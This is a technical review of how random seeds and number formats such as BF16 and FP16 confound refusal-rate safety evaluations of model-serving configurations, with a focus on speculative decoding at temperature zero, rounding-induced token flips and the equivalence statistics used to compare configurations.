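# Random Seeds and Number Formats as Confounds in Safety Evaluations of Model-Serving Configurations

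## Seeds, number formats and what it means for them to confound a safety test

A safety evaluation of a language model sends the model a fixed set of prompts, many of them requests for harmful help, and counts how often it refuses. Evaluators usually compare models, attacks or defences, but some compare ways of running the same model. They keep the weights fixed and test whether a change in software or hardware, usually made to save time or memory, also changes how often the model refuses.

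The random seed and the number format (dtype) can each change the text a model produces, which complicates comparisons between serving configurations. The seed fixes the random draws used to choose words. The number format sets how precisely the computer stores and computes the values inside the model. An evaluator who overlooks these settings may attribute their effects to the change being tested, or may miss a real effect of that change.

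### From prompt to refusal rate

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Software first wraps the user's prompt in a chat template (the markers and standing instructions that the model learned to expect around a message) and cuts the result into tokens. The model then computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, a score for how well that token would continue the text. The software turns logits into probabilities with a formula that involves the temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of the next token is:

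p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i and T is the temperature. Suppose a reply can start with one of only two tokens, "Sorry" with a logit of 2 and "Sure" with a logit of 1. At temperature 1, "Sorry" has a probability of 73%. At temperature 0.5 it has 88%, and as the temperature falls further its probability approaches 100%. A temperature of 0 would make the formula divide by zero, so engines instead always take the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding. At any higher temperature the software samples, drawing a token at random according to the probabilities.

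The chosen token becomes part of the text, the model computes new logits for the longer text, and the process repeats until the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. Each token influences all the later ones, so the first token in the example may well determine whether the reply is a refusal.

A scorer then gives the finished response a safety label, such as "refused" or "complied". In *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, Kadadekar (2026) scored responses with regular expressions, which search for set patterns of words, and with a second language model, which was not told how the responses were generated. The refusal rate is the share of prompts whose responses are labeled "refused". One of Kadadekar's models refused 79% of the requests from AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful prompts.

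Parts of this pipeline other than seeds and formats can also change the measured result. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ran an automated attack called GCG against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its success rate rose from 77% to 85% when they replaced Meta's chat template with the one in a popular software library, and fell to 47% when they left out the system message. They also compared two common judges on about 5.3 million responses and found biases of up to 24% between models. Small prompt sets add uncertainty too. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 42% to 58%.

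### What a seed controls

A computer's "random" numbers come from a generator that produces a fixed sequence from a starting value, called the seed. A simple sampler divides the range from 0 to 1 into one segment per token, each as long as that token's probability, and picks the token whose segment contains the next random number. If "Sorry" covers 0 to 0.73, a draw of 0.60 starts a refusal, but a draw of 0.80 does not. A different seed gives different draws, which may change the reply.

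All of this concerns inference seeds, which act while a finished model writes text. Training seeds fix the random choices made while a model learns, so different training seeds produce different models. The two seeds in *FACT* (Fares, Hajj Hassan and colleagues, 2026) are training seeds.

Greedy decoding makes no random draws, so the seed has no effect. In vLLM, a widely used open-source engine for running language models, the documentation for the temperature setting reads "Zero means greedy sampling". The function that picks the sampling mode checks the temperature first and, if it is effectively zero, returns the greedy mode before checking the seed. *Vega-Fafnir* (Khan and Kumar R, 2026) accordingly treats the choice of prompts as the only sampling in its greedy experiments.

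Repeating a temperature-zero evaluation with new seeds therefore provides very little evidence about how robust its safety result is. At most, it checks that the software decodes greedily. When Kadadekar reran a temperature-zero experiment with seeds 123 and 456, the texts matched byte for byte, as expected if nothing else changed. This limitation applies widely because, according to Beyer and colleagues, greedy decoding is the dominant setup in research on whether models withstand attacks.

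A fixed seed does not guarantee identical output, even at temperature zero, because the order in which a GPU adds numbers can depend on what else it is processing. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) notes that people commonly assume otherwise. Above temperature zero, the seed fixes the random draws, but the token probabilities can still shift slightly. Fu and colleagues found that probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shift the most from run to run. If the boundary between "Sorry" and "Sure" moves from 0.731 to 0.729, a draw of 0.730 selects a different word, even with the same seed.

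### What a number format is

A computer stores each value, such as a weight or a logit, in a fixed number of bits. One bit holds the sign. Some of the others hold an exponent, which sets the range of sizes the format can cover, and the rest hold a fraction, which sets how finely spaced the values are within that range.

| Format | Total bits | Exponent bits | Fraction bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | 8 | 23 |
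| FP16 | 16 | 5 | 10 |
| BF16 | 16 | 8 | 7 |
| FP8 (E4M3 variant) | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| FP8 (E5M2 variant) | 8 | 5 | 2 |

BF16 and FP16 take up the same memory, but BF16 keeps the range of FP32 at the expense of precision. It has fewer fraction bits, so it rounds more coarsely, and rounding can change which of two nearly equal logits is higher. Greedy decoding does not prevent this. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) compares greedy output in BF16 and FP16 on the same GPU. The text can differ between the two formats, although it repeats exactly within either format when requests are processed one at a time.

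A run involves at least three choices of number format: one for storing the weights, one for multiplying, and one for keeping running sums, since every entry of a matrix product is a long sum of small products. These formats can differ. LayerCast, a method from Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, stores weights in BF16 and converts each one to FP32 just before using it, so it computes at higher precision than it stores. According to PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2026), ordinary 16-bit matrix products typically keep their running sums in FP32, though some GPUs may cut partial sums down to 16 bits for speed, and PyTorch allows this by default for BF16.

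Even with all three fixed, the result can still change, because the order of addition also matters. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes a variant of LayerCast that changes only the order of the FP32 additions. On one small Llama model, this changed the score by one or two problems per benchmark.

Authors often blur these distinctions. Kadadekar describes a switch from FP16 to BF16 as a change of "accumulator dtype", meaning the format of the running sums. But the experiment ran on vLLM, where the option that takes those two values sets the format of "model weights and activations" (activations are the intermediate values that pass between layers). The switch therefore most likely changed the format used for storage and computation, while the sums stayed largely in FP32.

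### The serving configuration, and an operator's question

A serving configuration is everything about how a fixed model is run. The number format is one of many options in vLLM. Separate options control quantization (storing weights in fewer bits), the format of the cache that holds intermediate results for earlier tokens, the reuse of that cache between prompts, the routine that computes attention, and the number of GPUs that share the work. The configuration also includes the engine and its version, the hardware, and how the engine groups requests into batches.

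Some of these settings change without anyone choosing them. When its format option is left on "auto", vLLM runs a model published in BF16 in BF16, but runs a model published in FP32 in FP16. The same command can therefore run two copies of the same weights in different formats if they were saved in different formats.

Suppose an operator serves a model at temperature zero and wants to speed it up with speculative decoding. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the main model, called the target, checks them all in one pass. At temperature zero, the software keeps the proposed tokens before the first one that differs from the target's top choice, then adds one token from the target. If the draft model proposes four tokens and only the first three match the target's top choices, the text grows by four tokens for a single pass of the target.

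Every surviving token is one that the target would have chosen anyway, so in exact arithmetic the text is the same as without the draft model, and refusals cannot change. The operator still has reason to test refusals, because the draft model may have weaker safety training than the target, and a bug in the checking step could let through tokens that the target would not have chosen. The arithmetic also differs. Khan and Kumar R point out that the target scores several positions at once when it checks proposals but only one when it decodes normally, so the GPU runs different routines.

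In the natural test, the operator sends the same harmful prompts to the target model alone and to the target model with speculative decoding, then compares the refusal rates.

### Confounder, noise, effect modifier

A seed or a number format can disturb this test in three ways, and each calls for a different remedy.

It is a confounder if it differs between the two arms. Kadadekar's results appear to contain a small case. In the rows for BF16, the target-only refusal rate for one Llama model is 0.790 and the speculative rate is 0.780. The 0.790, however, seems to come from the earlier FP16 runs. Write R for the refusal rate, with the decoding method and the format in brackets, and the comparison splits into two parts:

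R(speculative, BF16) − R(target only, FP16)
= [R(speculative, BF16) − R(target only, BF16)] + [R(target only, BF16) − R(target only, FP16)]

The first bracket is the effect the operator wants to know, and the second is the effect of the format alone. Two arms cannot separate them. A one-point difference is little cause for concern, but a three-point rise from the format could cancel a three-point drop from speculative decoding in the same way. Adding a target-only arm in BF16 would separate the two effects.

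Seeds can confound in the same way above temperature zero, if each arm runs once with its own seed. Giving both arms the same seed does not fully solve this, because speculative decoding uses extra random draws to decide which proposals to accept, so the two arms stop using the same random numbers at the same points. It is easier to run each arm with many seeds, which averages out their influence because a seed has no consistent tendency towards refusal or compliance. Repeating the test does not remove the effect of a format mismatch.

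A seed or format acts as noise when it adds random error to both arms. If the operator samples at temperature 0.7 in both, for example, each measured refusal rate varies randomly around its true value, and so does the difference between them. This does not bias the comparison, but it can hide a small real effect. A coarser number format can add to the noise because it lets incidental details of the run change the generated text more easily. Yuan and colleagues averaged four sampled runs of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a mathematics benchmark and repeated this under six combinations of batch size and GPU count. The standard deviation of the averages was 0.47 percentage points in BF16, 0.17 in FP16 and 0.03 in FP32, though not every model they tested followed that order. More runs or more prompts reduce this kind of error.

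An effect modifier changes the effect of the feature being tested. If number format is one, speculative decoding might be harmless in one format and harmful in another. Yuan and colleagues found this kind of difference in output text when they varied hardware and batch size instead of speculative decoding. They ran a reasoning model greedily on a mathematics benchmark under twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. The text differed between combinations on only 2.2% of the problems in FP32, but on more than 90% in BF16. These figures measure changes in text, which need not change a label. Still, an operator who tested such a change only in FP32 and then served in BF16 would not have measured its effect in the format served, even with perfectly matched arms. Testing whether format modifies the effect of speculative decoding takes four arms, with and without it in each of two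 formats, and a comparison of the two differences.

### Flip rate and net change

Even with well-matched arms, the operator has to decide what counts as a change in refusals. Suppose that 100 prompts give these labels:

| | Speculative: refused | Speculative: complied | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target only: refused | 75 | 5 | 80 |
| Target only: complied | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

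Both arms refuse 80 of 100 prompts, so the net change, the difference between their overall refusal rates, is zero. But ten prompts flip, meaning they have different labels in the two arms, so the flip rate is 10%. If b of n prompts go from refused to complied and c go from complied to refused, the flip rate is (b + c)/n and the net change in refusals is (c − b)/n. The net change can't be larger in size than the flip rate, and it can be much smaller because flips in opposite directions cancel.

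The net change shows whether the service as a whole has become more permissive, but someone who relies on the model refusing particular requests needs the flips, above all the five prompts it used to refuse and now answers.

Byte-identity, a stricter measure than either of these, is taken before scoring and is the share of prompts on which two runs give exactly the same text. If it is 100% and the scorer always gives the same text the same label, there can be no flips. Regular expressions always label the same text the same way, but a language model acting as judge may not, since it has its own temperature, seed and number format.

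Kadadekar's main comparison shows how much these measures can differ. Of 2,859 response pairs, 267 differed somewhere in the text, so about 91% were byte-identical. The regular expressions gave different safety labels to only 10 pairs, a flip rate of 0.35%. On AdvBench, the two arms had identical refusal rates for all three pairs of draft and target models. This could mean that no AdvBench prompt flipped or that a few flips in opposite directions cancelled out, and only a prompt-by-prompt count of flips would distinguish the two cases.

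## Arithmetic evidence: how a change of number format alters the text

Rounding inside the model can explain why the texts changed in Kadadekar's comparison, and the way models word their refusals may explain why the labels hardly changed. Two studies have measured in detail how rounding changes text, but the evidence on refusals is less direct.

### From rounding to a different token

A number format can represent only certain values, and the spacing between neighbouring values grows with their size. The table gives the spacing near 20, a realistic size for a leading token's logit.

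| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Spacing near 20 | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 0.0000019 | about 3.4 × 10^38 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 0.0156 | 65,504 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 0.125 | about 3.4 × 10^38 |

Coarse spacing makes a sum depend on the order of addition. Between 256 and 512, BF16 can represent only even numbers. 257 lies halfway between 256 and 258, and the standard rule for halfway cases rounds it to 256. So (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. FP16 gives 258 either way, because its spacing at that size is 0.25.

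Since running sums usually stay in FP32, a real matrix product rarely loses whole numbers like this. Most of the rounding happens when a layer writes out its result in 16 bits, which can magnify a tiny difference. If one order of addition gives 20.3124 and another gives 20.3126, BF16 rounds them to 20.25 and 20.375.

Suppose that token A has a logit of 20.30 and token B has 20.26. In BF16 both round to 20.25, so they tie. The engine then needs a fixed rule to break the tie, such as choosing the token that comes first in the vocabulary, which may be B. In FP16 the logits become about 20.297 and 20.266, so A stays ahead.

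Rounding the final logits can create a tie between two tokens, A and B, but it cannot put B ahead if A's logit was larger, because rounding never moves a larger number below a smaller one. A reversal comes from errors earlier in the computation, which affect the two logits differently. For example, if A's logit is 20.30 and B's is 20.26, errors that lower A's by 0.03 and raise B's by 0.02 put B ahead by 20.28 to 20.27.

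Write z_A and z_B for the logits in one format, and e_A and e_B for the amounts by which the other format changes them. B overtakes A exactly when

e_B − e_A > z_A − z_B

The left side is the perturbation between the two leading candidates, and the right side is the top-two gap. In the example, the perturbation is 0.05 and the gap is 0.04, so the token changes. If both logits fell by the same amount, however large, the token would stay the same. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, by Du, Khan and colleagues, proves the general version, in which any token in the vocabulary may overtake the leader.

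Yuan and colleagues report two BF16 runs on the same question that diverged at one word. In the first run, the model chose "know", with a probability of 49.75% against 43.91% for "have". In the second, it chose "have", by 46.65% to 46.64%. The gap between the top two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so it was 0.125 in the first run and practically zero in the second. For logits between 16 and 32, 0.125 is exactly one BF16 step.

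After such a change, one run computes its next logits for a text ending in "know" and the other for a text ending in "have". These logits can differ by far more than any rounding error, so further tokens change, and the answers may differ in wording, reasoning and length. The two texts may share phrases again later, but they can no longer be byte-identical.

### BF16 against FP16 on the same GPU

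Du and colleagues measured how often this happens when only the format changes. They compared the greedy output of six models in BF16 and FP16. The models had 1.1 to 7 billion parameters and came from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMoE families. The prompts were school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark and, for some models, programming tasks from HumanEval and MBPP. Most comparisons used 100 prompts, one request at a time and at most 256 tokens per answer.

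The text diverged on 49% to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and benchmark. On the maths problems, the share was 49% for Mistral-7B, 59% for TinyLlama-1.1B, 66% for OLMoE, 69% for Llama-3.2-3B, 82% for Qwen2.5-3B and 100% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Ordinary rounding does not fully explain the 100% figure. In that model and two other Qwen models, FP16 produced unstable and sometimes invalid values between layers, probably because some values exceeded the largest number that FP16 can hold.

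Most of the ordinary divergence came from BF16. TinyLlama's text matched its FP32 text on 90% of prompts in FP16 but only 42% in BF16. For Qwen2.5-3B the figures were 82% and 23%. Outside the Qwen family, the first difference typically came 34 to 50 tokens into the answer. Of TinyLlama's 59 diverging pairs of maths answers, 24 also differed in length, in one case by 236 tokens.

TinyLlama's top-two gap was far smaller for diverging prompts than for agreeing ones. At the step where the texts split, the median gap was about 0.00001, and 30 of the 59 diverging prompts had exact ties in BF16. At a comparable step for the agreeing prompts, the median was about 5.9. Other measurements in the same study give somewhat different gaps but the same sharp contrast.

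Some of that contrast follows from the method, since texts can normally split only where two candidate tokens are nearly tied. The more informative result is that rounding errors inside the model were about equally large for prompts that diverged and prompts that didn't. The typical error was about 0.026 per logit, which shifts the difference between two logits by about 0.037. The diverging prompts were the ones that reached a step where a shift of that size was enough to change the next token.

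The model also resolved these near-ties in later layers. Du and colleagues read out the leading token after each of TinyLlama's 22 layers. By the next-to-last layer, that token matched the final choice for 90% of the agreeing prompts but only 39% of the diverging ones.

### Five attempts to restore agreement

If near-ties between the top two tokens cause the divergence, more precise arithmetic at those steps should remove part of it. Du and colleagues tried five interventions, two of which recomputed logits in FP32 only when the top-two gap fell below 0.001, at about 1% of steps.

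| Intervention on TinyLlama | Identical texts out of 100 maths prompts |
|---|---|
| None | 41 |
| Round logits to steps of 0.001 before comparing them | 41 |
| Multiply all logits by a constant | 41 |
| Recompute the 8 highest logits in FP32 at close calls | 63 |
| Recompute all logits in FP32 at close calls | 63 |
| Run both formats and let FP32 settle disagreements | 100 |

Rounding to steps of 0.001 fails because the two formats' logits typically differ by much more than that. Multiplying the logits by a constant fails because it enlarges the gap between the top two and the errors by the same factor. Recomputing works because it repeats the model's last matrix product at higher precision, and most of the correctable error arises in that product. Recomputing only the top two logits was enough, which is consistent with the flip condition when no third token is close. Running both formats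 works by construction but doubles the computation.

The gain from recomputing all logits was 36 percentage points for Llama-3.2-3B and zero for the DeepSeek-trained Qwen model. For Qwen2.5-3B, it was 3 points on one type of GPU and 20 on another. For TinyLlama, it disappeared when the engine processed eight requests together.

Using FP32 more widely sometimes made agreement worse. When the researchers recomputed TinyLlama's logits at every step, the number of identical texts fell from 63 to 60. That drop is well within the noise for 100 prompts, though recomputing at every step also did slightly worse on both programming benchmarks. When they also used FP32 for the normalization just before the last matrix product, the number fell to 44, which is harder to attribute to noise.

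The likely reason is that, with partial FP32, the last matrix product still receives different inputs in the two runs. One run's internal values have already been rounded in BF16 and the other's in FP16, and more precise arithmetic from that point does not undo the earlier rounding. Recomputing slightly changes each run's logits, so the runs sometimes pick different tokens at a step where they would otherwise have picked the same one. One such disagreement is enough to make the rest of the text diverge.

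Doing all the arithmetic in FP32 avoids most of this. It raised the number of identical pairs of texts to 88. The other 12 pairs still differed because one run had stored its weights in BF16 and the other in FP16, which left the two runs with slightly different weights. Converting them to FP32 afterwards could not restore the lost digits.

### One format, twelve hardware and batch settings

Yuan and colleagues also measured accuracy and length in their twelve-setting experiment, in which far more texts diverged in BF16 than in FP32. They tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on maths and programming benchmarks, using greedy decoding. Two were reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. The settings combined two types of GPU (L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32.

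The table shows how much the results varied across the twelve settings for one reasoning model and one ordinary model. AIME 2024 has 30 competition problems and MATH500 has 500. Accuracy spread is the standard deviation of the twelve scores, in percentage points. Length spread is the standard deviation of an answer's length in tokens, averaged over the problems.

| Model and measure | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
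|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME accuracy | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH500 accuracy | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME length | 9,190 | 5,990 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH500 length | 2,774 | 2,090 | 139 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME accuracy | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH500 accuracy | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0 |
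| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME length | 211 | 48 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH500 length | 53 | 15 | 0 |

The 9-point spread amounts to fewer than three answers on a test of 30 problems. On the larger benchmark, the same model's accuracy varied by only about one point, and FP16 was no better than BF16. The lengths are stronger evidence, because for the reasoning model they varied by thousands of tokens in both 16-bit formats, and FP32 removed nearly all of that variation.

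The size of the errors is consistent with the spacing between adjacent numbers in each format. Before the texts diverged, the probability of the reasoning model's top token on MATH500 varied about seven times as much in BF16 as in FP16, close to the eightfold difference in spacing. Smaller errors also delayed the divergence, which came after an average of about 65 tokens in BF16, 395 in FP16 and 1,826 in FP32.

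Full FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16, so Yuan and colleagues proposed LayerCast, which kept the share of diverging prompts below 3.4% and used 34% less memory than full FP32. This result is consistent with the poor results of partial FP32 in the TinyLlama experiments, because LayerCast does all the computation in FP32 and starts every run from the same BF16 weights, which avoids mismatches in both internal values and weights.

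### Why a safety label can survive a changed text

Neither study measured refusals, but both marked answers as right or wrong, and those labels usually changed much less than the text. In Du and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-3B wrote different code in BF16 and FP16 for 74% of 164 programming problems, but the test result changed between pass and fail for only four.

Maths answers were less stable. The same model's answers to 19 of 100 problems flipped between right and wrong. Nine were right only in BF16 and ten only in FP16, so the net change was one point. For Llama-3.2-3B, run with its own chat template, 2% of answers flipped. Maths may be more fragile partly because digits were much more common among the changed tokens than in the text as a whole, and a single wrong digit can make an answer wrong, whereas a refusal seldom depends on one token near the end.

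A refusal can also be worded in many ways. "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" and "I can't assist with this request" should receive the same label, as should two refusals that give different reasons. But if a scorer searches for set phrases, a rounding error can change the label by replacing a phrase on the scorer's list with one that isn't on it, even though the model still refuses.

The first few tokens of a response often show whether it will be a refusal. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B began the large majority of its refusals with "I", but almost none of its compliant answers. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) found that 87 of Qwen2.5-7B's 91 greedy refusals on one set of harmful prompts opened with "I'm sorry, but I". A simple classifier could also predict refusal from a model's internal values at the last token of the prompt,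 before the model had written anything. On each of seven models, it ranked a refused prompt above an answered one more than 99% of the time.

In *Do Stop Me Now*, Kainan and Zychlinski (2025) used only the probabilities of the first output token to sort about 3,000 chats into refusals, ordinary answers, greetings and replies to thanks, with 97% to nearly 100% accuracy on seven models. But their test was fairly easy, because they labeled chats by the kind of prompt rather than the actual response, and took the harmful prompts from AdvBench, whose requests are mostly blatant.

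If the opening largely determines the label, many changes to the text come too late to affect it. Of TinyLlama's 59 diverging maths answers, 45 first diverged after the eleventh token. Across the four models that Yuan and colleagues ran in BF16, the average position of the first difference on MATH500 ranged from 38 to 104 tokens. In most refusals, the model has already declined the request by that point, although harmful prompts might produce a different pattern of divergence.

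An early token choice is stable only if the logit gap between the two most likely tokens is wide. Suppose "I" has a probability of 95% at the start of a refusal and the second most likely token has 5%. The gap is then 2.9, about 80 times the typical shift of 0.037 in TinyLlama. A shift of 0.037 could change the choice between two tokens only if their probabilities were about as close as 51% and 49%. The measurements of Fu and colleagues are consistent with this, since rounding barely changed probabilities close to 0 or 1.

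None of these studies reports the top-two gap at the start of a refusal, so the wide gap remains an inference. Howard and colleagues support it indirectly. Sampling at temperature 2 halves every gap, yet on average 92% of the prompts their models refused under greedy decoding still led to refusals. Some of that stability came from models refusing in different words. Within four tokens, 43% of Qwen2.5-7B's samples had diverged from the greedy opening, but about 93% of its samples on the same benchmark were still refusals.

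Compliant answers may have narrower gaps at the first token without having less stable labels. In *SDialog* (2025), a paper on a toolkit for simulating conversations, the most likely first token for harmless requests was "Here", with an average probability of 26%. This average doesn't show how close the choice was on any one prompt. But if rounding changes "Here" to "To", the model will probably still answer the question.

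### Borderline prompts

If this reasoning is right, label flips will be concentrated among prompts on which the model is almost equally likely to refuse and comply. If "I" has a probability of 50.5% and "Sure" has 49.5%, their logits differ by only 0.02, which a rounding error could easily reverse. Such flips could go in either direction, so unless the rounding happens to favour one, the flip rate will be larger than the net change, as it was for Qwen2.5-3B's maths answers.

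These prompts may be rare. If the choice is always between one refusing and one complying token, and the probability of refusing is spread evenly between 0 and 100% across the prompts, then roughly 2% of prompts would fall in the range where a shift of 0.037 could change the choice. Blatantly harmful requests should cluster near 100%, so even fewer of them would fall in that range. An evaluation made up of such requests would therefore find few flips, but it would be weak evidence about ambiguous ones. Later experiments, described below, test whether the size of the gap predicts which labels flip.

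In *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for borderline inputs, which a model refuses in one number format and answers in another, and found them for several models.

The argument is weaker for reasoning models. They may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they refuse or comply, so rounding has many chances to change the text first. Kainan and Zychlinski gave their two reasoning models an empty thinking phase, so their results do not show how early a refusal becomes predictable when the model reasons.

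Long prompts may also be riskier. The model has to process the whole prompt before it can produce the first output token, and Du and colleagues estimate that the resulting error grows with the prompt's length. For TinyLlama, their rough estimate, which is not a measurement, is that errors from the earlier layers would be about as large as those from the last matrix product at around 850 tokens. This is relevant to attacks that hide a harmful request in a long text, because refusals often begin with the first token.

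The argument also depends on rounding errors being small. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the models that became unstable in FP16, the text typically diverged almost immediately, so there is no reason to expect the model to keep refusing the same prompts. FP8 and integer formats, covered later, can produce larger errors than BF16 and so can switch the model between refusing and complying on more prompts.

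## A matched comparison at temperature zero: speculative decoding with seeds and formats varied

The two rounding studies graded maths answers and code, so they provide only indirect evidence about refusals. Kadadekar's experiment measured refusals directly, keeping the temperature at zero while varying the decoding method, seed and number format. It therefore tests whether safety labels stay the same when the text changes.

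### Models, prompts and runs

The experiment used three pairs of models, each a larger target and a smaller draft from the same family: Llama-3.2-3B with Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-3B with Qwen2.5-1.5B, and Qwen2.5-1.5B with Qwen2.5-0.5B. The pairs ran in vLLM on a laptop GPU, in FP16 except in the format test. The 953 prompts came from six sets.

| Prompt set | Prompts | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
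| AdvBench | 100 | Refusal of blatantly harmful requests |
| Jailbreak amplification (Kadadekar's own) | 120 | Refusal of jailbreak-style requests |
| BBQ | 198 | Social bias |
| TruthfulQA | 50 | Resistance to common misconceptions |
| MMLU | 285 | General knowledge |
| ARC-Challenge | 200 | School science |

The first four sets make up 468 safety prompts. The other two check whether the models' general ability changes.

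The three targets and two of the drafts first answered all 953 prompts on their own, producing 4,765 outputs. Each pair then answered the same prompts with speculative decoding under two acceptance rules, producing 2,859 outputs per rule. Finally, each pair answered 420 of the safety prompts at five speculation lengths, with the draft proposing between 1 and 12 tokens at a time. These 6,300 outputs brought the core of the study to 16,783. Kadadekar calls these "paired samples", but the total counts each output separately, and all of them come from the same 953 prompts.

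The acceptance rule determines which of the draft model's proposals are kept. Strict rejection sampling preserves the target model's probabilities exactly. *Cactus* (Hao and Mou) points out that typical acceptance keeps more proposals but distorts those probabilities. At temperature zero the two rules are practically the same, because both keep a proposal only if it is the target model's top choice.

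A further 44,066 outputs came from variations on this design: a draft model trained to prefer harmful answers, a draft model compressed to 4 bits, two new seeds, and BF16. Kadadekar also ran a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with speculative decoding but never without it, so the effect of speculative decoding on that model can't be measured.

### The screen's three criteria

Kadadekar named the test the Typical-Acceptance Invariance Screen. It compares a target-only arm with a speculative arm using byte-identity, an equivalence test and an effect size called Cohen's h.

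A configuration receives a "strong" flag if its byte-identity is at least 99.5%. Below that, it can still receive a "moderate" flag by meeting the other two criteria, so changed text alone cannot make it fail.

The equivalence test (TOST, for "two one-sided tests") reverses the usual burden of proof. An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption of no difference, and a small study will often fail to reject that assumption even when it is false. TOST starts from the assumption that the true difference is at least as large as some margin Δ, here 3 percentage points, and declares equivalence only if the data reject this in both directions. Write d for the observed difference and SE for its standard error, the typical size of the chance error in d. At the 5% level, the test passes if

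−Δ < d − 1.645 × SE and d + 1.645 × SE < Δ

The whole 90% confidence interval has to fit inside the margin. With a standard error of 1 point, an observed difference of 1 point passes, because the interval runs from −0.6 to 2.6. With a standard error of 2 points, the same difference fails, because the interval runs from −2.3 to 4.3.

Cohen's h measures the distance between two rates, p₁ and p₂, on a transformed scale:

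h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

The transformation stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a fall from 98% to 96.4% gives about the same h as a fall from 50% to 45%, roughly 0.1 in size. The screen requires h to stay below 0.1 in size on every prompt set. Because h depends only on the two rates and not on the number of prompts, a small h from a small sample may be due to chance.

Kadadekar set the cutoff at 0.1 after seeing the data, roughly four times the largest h among 17 AdvBench comparisons, and acknowledges that this is circular. A check on held-out comparisons helped little, because 16 of the 17 values were exactly zero and the only other one, 0.024, was in the group that set the cutoff. The results would also pass at 0.2, a conventional threshold for a small effect, so the conclusion about h doesn't depend on this choice.

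Two other statistics matter for reading the results. McNemar's test considers only the prompts whose labels flipped. If b prompts go from refused to complied and c go the other way, and neither direction is more likely, the split should resemble b + c tosses of a fair coin. The exact p-value is

p = 2 × P(X ≤ min(b, c))

where X is the number of heads in b + c tosses, and any result above 1 counts as 1. One flip in one direction and three in the other give a p-value of 0.625. Even when every flip goes the same way, it takes six of them to bring the p-value below 0.05.

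The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that a study of a given size would be likely to detect, usually with a probability of 80%. For two independent groups of n responses with a refusal rate of about p, it is roughly

2.8 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

With 468 prompts and a rate of 77%, this gives 7.7 points. Kadadekar reports values of 7.4 to 8.3 points for individual comparisons.

### Speculative decoding in FP16

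In FP16, there is good evidence that speculative decoding had little effect on the safety labels. Under strict rejection sampling, the share of identical texts ranged from 88% to 92% across the three pairs, and few of the changed texts had a new label. Under typical acceptance, only two to four of each pair's 953 prompts changed label, in no consistent direction.

McNemar's test showed no significant change, but there were too few flips for any result to be significant. The equivalence test is more informative because a paired difference has a small standard error when nearly all the paired results agree. Chimeraforge's *Technical Report — Conclusive Synthesis, Phase 6 — Extended Appendices*, a set of data tables from the website that hosts Kadadekar's research archive, gives the intervals. For each pair under typical acceptance, the 90% interval for the change in the overall safety rate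 ran from −0.56 to +0.56 points, well inside the margin. These tests pool the four safety sets, although Kadadekar describes a separate test for each task. Pooling could hide a change confined to one set, but the rate on each set was also the same with and without speculative decoding.

The records have two unresolved problems. Chimeraforge lists ten safety flips under strict rejection sampling in one place and seven changed labels in another. Two of the 27 core equivalence tests, both on capability questions, did not pass. Kadadekar attributes this to scores of exactly 100% in both arms, which is hard to reconcile with the targets' overall capability scores of 58% to 72%. Neither problem is large enough to change the findings on refusals.

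Arithmetic can explain the texts that did change. *Lossless but Not Free* (2026), a separate study of speculative decoding on consumer hardware, reports an experiment with no draft model. A compressed model running on Apple's graphics software scored the same text twice, once with the last tokens in a batch of five and once with one token at a time. The logits shifted by up to about 0.1, enough to reverse near-ties. Speculative decoding also processes tokens in batches whenever the target model checks several proposals in one pass.

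The draft's own safety training made no difference to the output. On its own, the 1-billion-parameter Llama draft scored 11 points lower on the safety prompts than its target. Kadadekar then made a less safe draft by training it on 12,800 pairs of answers with the preference labels reversed, which taught it to favour the harmful answer. Its refusal rate on AdvBench prompts fell from 93% to 2%. When this draft proposed tokens for the unmodified target, all 4,006 outputs were byte-identical to those with the ordinary draft. The 4-bit draft gave the same result.

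This is what the algorithm should do at temperature zero, and Kadadekar presents it as a check on the software rather than a discovery. The check is useful for finding bugs in the acceptance step. Output would also be identical if the engine had failed to load the new draft model, so a fall in the share of accepted proposals would confirm that the model had loaded.

The labels call for some caution because the regular expressions and the judge model agreed no better than chance in this study, as Kadadekar reports in *Technical Report — Conclusive Synthesis, Phase 6*. He attributes this to the regular expressions measuring the wording of a refusal and the judge measuring the safety of the content. The result held under each scorer separately, but the variations, including the BF16 runs, were scored only with the regular expressions.

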